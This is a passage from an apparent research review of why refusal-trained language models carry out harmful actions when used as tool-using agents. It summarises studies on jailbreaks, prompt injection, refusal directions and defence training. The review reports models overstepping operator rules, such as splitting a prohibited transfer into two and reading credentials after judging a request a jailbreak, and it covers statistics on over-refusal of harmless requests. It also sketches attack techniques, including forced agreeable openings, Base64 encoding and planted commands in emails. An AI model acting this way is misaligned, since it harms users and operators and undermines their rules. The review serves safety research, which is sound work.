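Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser and paired each with a closely matched request for a chatbot. For example, the chatbot was asked to write a blackmail message, and the browser agent was asked to write one and send it to a given address. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Adding about 25,000 tokens of web-page text before the chat requests had no such effect, so long inputs don't explain the difference. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a similar result from Chiang and colleagues, whose web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that the same model always refused on its own.

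In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for written refusals and forbidden tool calls in the same conversation. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as finance and law, then asked for protected records, usually with the help of a known jailbreak technique. One system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Even then, 219 of about 4,500 conversations contained both a written refusal and a forbidden tool call. When another system prompt urged the models to use their tools freely, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 conversations and also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude, the share was 7%.

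These numbers are hard to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira looked for refusals only in the final reply, after the tool calls had ended. A model might query a patient database, see the results, and then decline to share them. In 167 of the 219 conversations the model made only one forbidden call. They consider this hard to explain as exploration, but it also fits a model that began refusing after it saw the result of its first query. The query may itself be a breach, as they argue, but querying and then refusing is a different failure from refusing and acting at the same time. GPT-5.2 gave a clearer example of the second failure when it sometimes replaced personal data with placeholders in its written text while putting the real values into a tool call.

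Their explanation, the dual pathway hypothesis, is that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the first. But some of their own results suggest a closer connection, because written safety instructions evidently influence the choice of tool calls. The system prompt with safety instructions raised the share of conversations without a forbidden call in all six models, including from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2.

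### Five versions of one request

Moving a request from a chatbot to an agent changes several things at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated them using AgentHarm, a public set of harmful agent requests with matching tools. They gave each request to eight open models in five versions:

1. The model is an ordinary assistant with no tools and has to answer in prose.
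2. The system prompt describes an autonomous agent, but there are still no tools.
3. The input lists tools that could carry out the task, but the model still has to answer in prose.
4. The system prompt also tells the model to use tools where it can, though the request still asks for prose.
5. The request tells the model to carry out the task with the tools.

The table gives the share of harmful requests refused in four of these versions:

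| Model | Chat (1) | Agent prompt only (2) | Tools listed (3) | Told to use tools (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
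| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent had little effect on refusal. Listing the tools lowered refusal in every model, even though the request still asked for prose. This accounted for 23 to 62% of the total drop, which ranged from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. These two models refused almost equally often in chat, so a chat test would not have revealed the difference.

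The chat refusal rates may be too high, however. AgentHarm's requests ask for actions, and a chatbot may decline to send an email because it has no way to send one. In chat, the models declined between 30 and 82% of harmless requests, and the Gemma models mostly mentioned their lack of tools or access when they did. For harmful requests, replies that gave only this reason made up about 5% at most. But the two Llama models usually refused without giving any reason, so it is unclear how many of their refusals were because of harm. The measures also differed, since a second model judged the chat replies, while a script checked tool calls for the functions that the harmful task needed.

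Llama-3.1-8B has the most striking drop but is also the least reliable case. It refused 7.5% of the full set of AgentHarm requests in a single exchange, but 31.6% when it could work over several turns. For most of the other models, the single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates were close. Llama-3.1-8B also fully completed only about 6% of the harmful tasks in which it called a harmful tool.

The same gap can appear when the rule comes from the system prompt. In a second experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, the system prompt prohibited sharing other people's private information with unauthorised recipients, and the user asked the model to do so. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests when it had to answer in prose and 0.4% when it had to use a tool. For gpt-oss-20b the rates were 34.0% and 29.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

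In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) report a similar gap for a bank's limit of $1,000 per transfer. Llama 3.1 70B never suggested breaking the rules in text, but with a transfer tool it broke them or tried to in 12 to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a model refused to move $2,000 when it had no tool, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000, which the rules also prohibited. The comparison is uneven, because a model without the tool can break the rules only by recommending a prohibited transfer. Still, these rules were in the input, as an operator's instructions would be, so the gap extends beyond prohibitions that a model learned in refusal training.

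### A higher threshold for refusing

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models with tools refuse less because they no longer represent requests as harmful. They computed one harm direction from chat requests and another from tool requests. The chat direction separated harmful tool requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913, and the tool direction did about as well on chat requests. The models therefore still represent harm when they have tools, in a form partly shared with chat. However, the two directions had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, while directions computed from separate halves of the data within one setting were nearly identical.

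They then compared refusal rates for requests with the same harm reading, meaning the same position along a common harm direction. In chat, the models refused most harmful requests even when the reading was low. With tools, they rarely refused below a certain reading and usually refused above it. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The researchers conclude that a request has to look more harmful before a model with tools will refuse it.

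That conclusion assumes that the reading measures perceived harm and not the coming refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues took the reading at the last token before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Their harm and refusal directions were also closely aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.97 after correcting for measurement noise. Some of what they call perceived harm may therefore be the coming refusal. Measuring harm at the end of the user's message, as Zhao and colleagues did, would better test whether the two settings differ in recognising harm or in acting on it.

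The two settings also seem to rely on partly different neurons. The researchers ranked neurons in four late layers by how much more they contributed to the harm signal in chat than with tools, and vice versa. They then replaced the activations of the top neurons in each ranking with their averages on harmless requests. When they replaced at least 800 neurons, each group mattered more for the harm signal in its own setting. This was true in all seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

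These results resemble a double dissociation, but the researchers measured the strength of an internal signal, not whether the model refused. They also chose the neurons by selecting those that contributed more in one setting, so some crossover was likely even when they tested new requests. The pattern didn't hold consistently for attention heads or for gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model.

Another experiment suggests that refusals in chat and refusals with tools share some mechanisms, because weakening one direction can disrupt both. The researchers ablated a refusal direction in increasing doses, using only requests that the model refused in both settings. In every model where both kinds of refusal eventually failed, refusals with tools failed at lower doses. The difference in dose is only a single dissociation, which could arise if one mechanism served both settings but was easier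 to disrupt when tools were present.

In Llama-3.1-70B, refusals with tools were also easier to break by adding text to the request. An automated search for a short string to add broke every tool refusal it tried within 40 steps, but none of the chat refusals. In Ministral-3-8B, it broke nearly all of both. The test used only 8 to 12 requests per model. The two settings also aren't perfectly matched, because the search aimed for a tool call in one and a compliant opening phrase in the other.

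### Restoring the refusal signal

If listing tools weakens the refusal signal, restoring the signal should stop the harmful calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* tests this on 2,304 prompts that present each request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus wording that pressures the model. With tools, the five models made forbidden calls on 10 to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, which rose to 66% under pressure.

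The researchers then patched the component along the refusal direction from each chat prompt into the matching tool prompt:

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | By making a safe call | By making no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |

In four of the five models, most unsafe calls remained after the edit. Where the edit did work, it mostly stopped the model from calling any tool, and 80 to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, an edit strong enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests.

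The low recovery rates could also mean that the researchers chose the wrong direction. They took it from late layers, about four-fifths of the way through each model, by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. Removing it lowered refusals in chat for three models but raised them for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B, the opposite of what removing a refusal direction should do. Only the direction for Command R 7B passed a check from Arditi and colleagues, which tests whether removing the direction leaves the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Even for that model, restoring the signal prevented only a third of the unsafe calls, though the model had made few to begin with. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that this edit is not enough, but weak evidence about how much refusal as a whole contributes.

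### Teaching refusal in text alone

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied a simpler decision: whether to fetch a web page. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. The models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of the requests, and 33.6% of those calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so the models probably weren't refusing because of what they had read on the page. However, fetching a page is a mild action, and a model could reasonably read one before refusing to misuse it. On average, 74.5% of the replies that followed a call were harmful.

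The decision to call the tool depends on what the user wants. When the request was to summarise the same page, the models fetched it at least 95% of the time. In the harmful requests, replacing only the requested action, such as explaining how to produce something, with a neutral phrase changed the rate of calling by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing only the harmful topic changed it by 8. So models don't hold back from a call just because the subject matter is alarming.

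A model can also give a harmful answer without calling the tool. Mistral-7B would look like the safest of the seven models if only tool calls were counted, because it fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests. When it didn't fetch the page, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time.

To test for a shared mechanism, Nawal and colleagues computed a refusal direction from written replies, with no tool present, and steered the models along it as they decided whether to fetch the page. Compared with a random direction, this changed the rate of calling in four of the seven models:

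| Model | Change in calls on harmful requests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −71.4 |
| Hermes-3-8B | −33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.9 |

The other three models aren't evidence against a shared mechanism, because Nawal and colleagues report that the comparison had hit a ceiling or floor in each. So the direction had some effect in every model where the test could detect one. But a shared refusal mechanism should lower the rate of calling, and in Qwen2.5-7B the rate rose. Nawal and colleagues also chose the strength of the edit separately for each model in an exploratory search, so the effect sizes aren't comparable across models.

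In a more practical test, the researchers trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the later test. Learning to refuse in words also reduced tool calls on harmful requests, by 19.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 in Hermes-3-8B and 61.5 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. These three models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of the harmless requests, so they hadn't simply stopped using the tool.

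The same training disrupted normal tool use in the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched only 80.7% of the pages it should have. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool-call tokens. Each model was trained only once, with the same recipe, so these failures may come from the recipe rather than from any lack of connection between words and actions. The three models where the training worked still made harmful calls on roughly 28 to 51% of requests.

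### A fairer comparison with injections

Experiments that look for a mechanism shared by content-safety and security failures need to account for the effect of tool use. Switching from written answers to tool calls can by itself cut refusal by tens of percentage points, so comparing chat jailbreaks with injections that hijack an agent can't isolate the effect of the attack. A model that refuses the nerve-agent question but forwards the invoices may just have weaker refusals when tools are present. The comparison therefore also needs the harassment request, to test whether the model refuses harmful requests when it has tools.

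The findings also give a reason not to rely on refusal training for protection against injected commands. What a model learns about refusing in words carries over only partly to its actions, even when the user openly makes a plainly harmful request. If Rodríguez and colleagues are right that tools raise the threshold for refusal, a harmless-looking command like the one in the invoice email is even less likely to be refused. An emailed command to send harassing messages might well trigger a refusal, and text training like that of Nawal and colleagues might make this more likely. Their experiments didn't include such commands, and *Behavior Beyond Text* leaves them to future work.

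### When the model reasons first

Most of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from open models that answered without reasoning first. Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, as did *Behavior Beyond Text*. The seven models that Nawal and colleagues trained had at most 12 billion weights, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. In the five-version comparison, only gpt-oss-20b always reasons. Its refusal rate fell by about 20 percentage points, less than for most of the others, but one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning was the cause.

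Reasoning alone doesn't remove the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira allowed their six models up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and all six still sometimes made forbidden calls while refusing in writing. They sorted the failures with a keyword classifier, a rough method they describe as exploratory. It classified 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 failures as cases where the model identified the risk in its reasoning but made the call anyway.

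In one of these cases, the model recognised a jailbreak and decided not to comply. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The dual pathway hypothesis doesn't fit this case well, because the reasoning led directly to the tool call. The model had judged the content correctly, and its mistake was to assume that other software would check the user's permissions. A stronger refusal signal might still have stopped the call.

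## Does better instruction-following make both failures worse?

The bookkeeper's assistant is useful because it follows written instructions, so it forwards last month's invoices when the bookkeeper asks. It will also forward them to a thief if it reads an email with that instruction. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes weaknesses of this kind as "insecure features rather than bugs". The nerve-agent question fits the same description, because the model answers a question it should not have answered. On this view, both failures happen because the model is too obedient, and making it more obedient makes both more common.

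"Better instruction-following" can mean that a model complies with more of the instructions it encounters, or that it is better at carrying out the ones it should follow. An assistant that improved in the second sense would be less likely to obey an attacker's instruction to forward invoices.

### Objectives that compete

The argument began with jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) pointed out that developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and that an attacker can make these objectives conflict. They called this pattern competing objectives. One attack tells the model to start its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, so instruction training favours writing it. A refusal would then be an unlikely continuation, so training to predict text favours answering the request. When Wei and colleagues replaced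 the phrase with a plain greeting, the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

Their other explanation was mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model has abilities its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably included nothing like them. This failure requires ability, because a model can't answer a request it can't decode. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger wouldn't resolve competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards, and that it might make mismatched generalisation worse.

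Mismatched generalisation applies easily to injections, since training on short conversations with simple constraints may not prepare a model for a command buried in a long tool result. The idea of competing objectives is harder to apply. The assistant reading the invoice email has one instruction from the bookkeeper and one from a stranger, and a stronger tendency to follow the bookkeeper's could protect it.

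Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this competition inside two models with 7 billion weights. They put an agreeable opening either inside the user's message or just after the marker that ends it, where it looks like the start of the model's own reply. Moving the opening after the marker raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 0% to between 16% and 58% on three sets of harmful requests. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of the attention heads that contributed most to this difference. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it made the attack more successful, and a continuation head if zeroing it made the attack less successful.

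| Heads switched off in Llama-2 | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Three safety heads | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Three continuation heads | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Three random heads | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |

The results for the random heads show that damage alone doesn't produce these changes. But Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on attack success, apparently on the same three datasets, so the sorting partly explains the opposite signs in the table. Most successful attacks still worked without the continuation heads.

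The safety heads did different jobs in the two models. With them switched off, Llama-2 recognised 51.5% of harmful requests as harmful, down from 89.0%. Switching them off in Qwen2.5 did not affect recognition, and the researchers concluded that the heads in that model mainly carry out the refusal.

A model's tendency to continue a text also differs from its tendency to obey instructions. Deng and colleagues didn't test injections, so it is unknown whether the continuation heads contribute to them. Switching those heads off in an agent that reads the invoice email would be a simple way to test this.

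### One threshold or two

Two hypothetical models illustrate what the obedience argument predicts. Both score every request on how harmful it looks and how doubtful its author's authority is. The one-threshold model adds the two scores and complies if the total is below 6. The two-threshold model complies only if each score is below 6.

Suppose a researcher tests both on four groups of requests, with scores spread evenly over these ranges:

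| Group | Harm | Doubt | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests from the user | 4 to 9 | 0 | Refuse |
| Commands planted in emails, harmless in content | 0 | 3 to 8 | Ignore |
| Legitimate requests that sound alarming | 0 to 5 | 0 | Carry out |
| Instructions in a file that the user wants followed | 0 | 1 to 6 | Carry out |

The two models behave identically. Each carries out 40% of the harmful requests, because scores between 4 and 6 make up two-fifths of the range from 4 to 9. Each obeys 60% of the planted commands and makes no mistakes on the legitimate groups. The difference appears only when the developer lowers a threshold from 6 to 4:

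| | Harmful requests carried out | Planted commands obeyed | Alarming but legitimate requests refused | Legitimate file instructions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before the change | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| One threshold, lowered | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Two thresholds, harm lowered | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Two thresholds, doubt lowered | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

In the one-threshold model, any change that reduces jailbreaks also reduces injections and impairs both kinds of legitimate work. In the two-threshold model, each repair reduces one kind of failure and impairs only the corresponding kind of legitimate work. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change one kind of training and measure all four columns. Changing both kinds at once can't distinguish them, because a two-threshold model with both thresholds at 4 produces the same row as the one-threshold model.

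Another test needs no retraining. Suppose an email tells the assistant to send a colleague a snide message, with a harm score of 4 and a doubt score of 4. The one-threshold model adds these to get 8 and doesn't send the message, while the two-threshold model sends it because neither score reaches 6. The researcher would first have to check that the model sends the same message when the bookkeeper asks, and that it obeys a harmless command from the same email. The test needs a milder message than the opening section's harassment email, which is too vicious to distinguish the two models.

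A developer can also improve the scores without changing the thresholds. If training moved the disguised harmful requests from the range 4 to 9 up to the range 6 to 11, both models would refuse all of them without refusing any more legitimate requests. So a fall in failures without a rise in over-refusal suggests that the model has become better at judging requests, not just less willing to comply.

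### Refusing more and refusing better

If chat models differed mainly in how willing they were to comply, the ones that refused the most harmless requests would answer the fewest harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Their results on OR-Bench, a test with harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely sound risky, include these:

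| Model | Harmful prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek seem to differ only in threshold. Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both, so those two must differ in judgement, not just in threshold. The lack of correlation across models doesn't rule out a trade-off within each model, because differences in judgement between models could hide it. Several models also answered almost no harmful prompts, so there is little variation among them to correlate with the other measure.

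*RefusalBench* (2026) found something similar in leading models asked about biology. It scored them on Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model, but its J was near zero, so it refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7, although it refused about half as often.

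Over-refusal in a commercial product may not come from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models now do well on the older over-refusal tests. On the harder OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal.

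Such filters can seriously reduce a model's usefulness. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 returned refusals for 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases, all of them blocks imposed before the model had written anything. These refusals are not evidence about whether one tendency inside the model governs both failures.

### Capability and vulnerability

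A large public competition did not find that more capable models are easier to hijack. They should be if obedience makes injections succeed, since more capable models generally follow instructions better. In the competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

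Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack (r = −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among Claude models, the success rate fell from 1.3% for the smallest to 0.5% for the most capable. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability. But a science test is a poor measure of instruction-following, so this is only indirect evidence against the obedience argument.

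*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports attack success rates near 100% across models in an earlier competition. Repeated attempts can explain much of a gap like this, because Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts. An attack with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 500 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though. In the main competition, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios, despite about 12,000 attempts in all.

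Size doesn't predict vulnerability either. Bazinska and colleagues took attacks from a crowdsourced collection of 194,331 and ran them on 34 models. They found no correlation between size and security, though models that reasoned more were safer. Their overall score combines attacks by users with attacks through data, so it can't show whether models vulnerable to one are also vulnerable to the other. In *INFUSE*, injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Yu and colleagues compared models that did the legitimate task about equally well and measured attack success rates of 47.0% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 27.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

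One result does support the obedience argument. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) gave Qwen3 models passages containing an instruction that conflicted with the requested task. The 1.7-billion-parameter model followed that instruction 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74%, and the 32-billion model 95%. The smallest model mostly stayed on task because it couldn't carry out the conflicting instruction.

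This finding is compatible with the competition results. Ability limits how often an attack can work, because the model has to be able to understand the command and carry it out. Training determines how often a capable model obeys a command it shouldn't. Comparing models from one family with similar training mostly shows the effect of ability, while comparing models from different companies mostly shows the effect of training.

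For jailbreaks, the trend goes against the obedience argument. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models to attack other language models and found that attacks succeeded less often as the target became more capable. Success depended on the capability gap between attacker and target, and attackers lost their advantage once the target surpassed them. The most capable models also tend to get the most safety training, so their resistance may come from that training rather than from their capability.

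Few evaluations report both failures for the same models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did so when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests that used public jailbreaks, and the American models in 5 to 12%. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. A single threshold would produce this pattern, but so would two separate thresholds if the American companies had worked on both and DeepSeek on neither.

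### Commands that fit the user's task

Whether a planted command succeeds may depend more on what it asks for than on how well the model follows instructions. In the informal trials on 42 models discussed in the section on role confusion, commands to add a phrase to the answer succeeded 88.5% of the time, while commands to replace the answer with the phrase succeeded 34.4% of the time, or 38.5% when worded more forcefully.

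The results suggest a model that follows as many instructions as it can and usually drops the stranger's when it has to choose. A model that obeyed any instruction it read would have obeyed the stranger's commands about equally often whether or not they interfered with the user's task. If that is right, following the user more faithfully would protect only against commands that interfere with the user's task. It would not protect against the invoice email, because the assistant can forward the invoices and still write a perfect summary of the inbox.

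The 88.5% somewhat overstates the attacker's success, because a trial counted as a success if the phrase appeared without a warning, and the compatible command was to do almost exactly that. But the same trials also included a support agent that could issue refunds, where every command was to make the same payment. A calm instruction worked in 24 of 48 trials, while an open instruction to ignore the refund policy worked in 9 of 48. Conflict with the operator's rules seems to make models more resistant to a command, much as conflict with the user's task does.

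In terms of the invented models, the doubt score may therefore partly measure whether a command conflicts with the job, rather than who wrote it. If so, an attacker can keep doubt low by asking for something that fits the job. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around such actions. In one, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

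### What defence training costs an agent

Refusing is enough to stop a jailbreak, but an agent that encounters an injection still has to finish the user's task, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*. An agent that stops whenever an email looks suspicious will keep the invoices safe, but the bookkeeper won't get a summary.

In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao measured this drawback with 97 ordinary agent tasks from AgentDojo and 1,000 adversarial prompts. They tested small models trained with two older defenses against injections, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ uses separators to distinguish instructions from data, and SecAlign trains a model to prefer answering the user's instruction over a planted one. They also tested the revised version of SecAlign that Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025).

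| Model and training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |

The first action comes before the agent has read any outside text, so these failures can't be reactions to a suspected attack. The models with StruQ mostly produced malformed tool calls, and those with SecAlign often replied that they couldn't use tools. On 99% of the tasks, Mistral with SecAlign repeated such failures until it ran out of steps. But Llama with StruQ usually recovered, so a failed first action doesn't always ruin the task.

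The older defences also made models refuse 25 to 71% of 61 harmless technical texts that used words like "bypass" and "override". Li and Zhao report that three of the four models with these defences also stopped fewer attacks than before. Many of those attacks were harmful requests presented as fiction or in code, so the drop is only weak evidence about resistance to injections.

Li and Zhao conclude that defence training creates a fundamental conflict between safety and competence. Their own table is evidence against this, because Meta-SecAlign barely reduced competence, although the comparison isn't exact because they ran it on a slightly newer Llama than the undefended model. Chen and colleagues traced much of the damage from SecAlign to its training examples, which always put the planted command at the end of the data. Models therefore learned to ignore whatever instruction came last.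 In AgentDojo that was often the user's request, and the model replied with nothing.

Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted commands at the start instead. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The undefended model completed 59.8%, and attacks on it succeeded 14.7% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the defended model. Raising a single threshold for compliance couldn't have made the model both more useful and harder to hijack, so the training must have improved its judgement of which instructions to follow, at least for the fairly simple attacks in that test.

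Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. He et al. had two automated tools attack Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then tried three new kinds of attack, on 40 other tasks, against the models retrained by reinforcement learning. The most effective one hijacked the model trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, and the model trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

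The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, but by only 2.5 and 5 percentage points. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the main result amounts to 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and that the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The study compared two collections from different tools, so it doesn't show that retraining was worse than not retraining. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a case that comes closer, in which adding generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

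He and colleagues think that the attack tools found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and kept rewording them. The model then learns to resist those tricks but remains vulnerable to others, which is Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation in a new setting. To test this idea, He and colleagues measured how well the tricks in each tool's collection of attacks accounted for attacks that neither tool had produced. Coverage soon stopped improving for both tools, even as the collections kept growing.

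Their own method rewards the attack tool for finding new tricks, and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task before taking it. Attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times still hijacked the resulting agents on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Zorz reports that the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of the 97 ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before retraining, a difference of three tasks. In this case, training the agent to follow the user's instructions more closely was the defence against obeying injected ones, and it did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary tasks.

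## Does repairing one failure repair the other?

After training the bookkeeper's assistant to ignore the invoice email, a developer can ask it the nerve-agent question. If it refuses more often than before, the security training has carried over to content safety, as one would expect if the two failures had a common cause. Researchers at OpenAI ran tests of this kind in 2024 and 2026 and found carry-over both times, but the design of each test allows other explanations.

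### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the ranking of instruction sources that OpenAI's models now follow. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and blamed jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaked system prompts on this one flaw.

In some of their training examples, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one. To make these, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts with different ranks and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. In other examples, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds and compared it with a copy that had received only the general part of the training.

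Jailbreaks were left out of the training data to test whether the training would carry over to them, and resistance to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%. Resistance also improved against injections through tools other than web browsing, which were left out too.

Two details make the jailbreak result hard to interpret. The researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a model that had learned only to rank sources would have had no reason to resist them. The training examples also included some jailbreak-like text. The model learned to refuse when a user told it to become a bot without restrictions, a common type of jailbreak, and there was nothing else to answer.

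The trained model also more often refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. It may therefore have learned, in part, to treat attack-like wording as a sign of an attack. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) analyses defence training and links such shortcuts to false refusals. This shortcut would help against many jailbreaks and injections, but not against an invoice email that reads like ordinary office correspondence.

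*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind OpenAI's claim that the two failures have the same root cause. The researchers trained a model on the short conversations described in the opening section. A second model, which had no safety training, wrote the less trusted message in each conversation, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the results. They excluded jailbreak tasks because a script can't grade them objectively.

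The retrained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, scored 1.00 on OpenAI's internal injection test, up from 0.44 for GPT-5-Mini. The score on the public test CyberSecEval 2 rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Unsafe behaviour in sensitive conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the retrained model's system prompt contained rules against the content in question.

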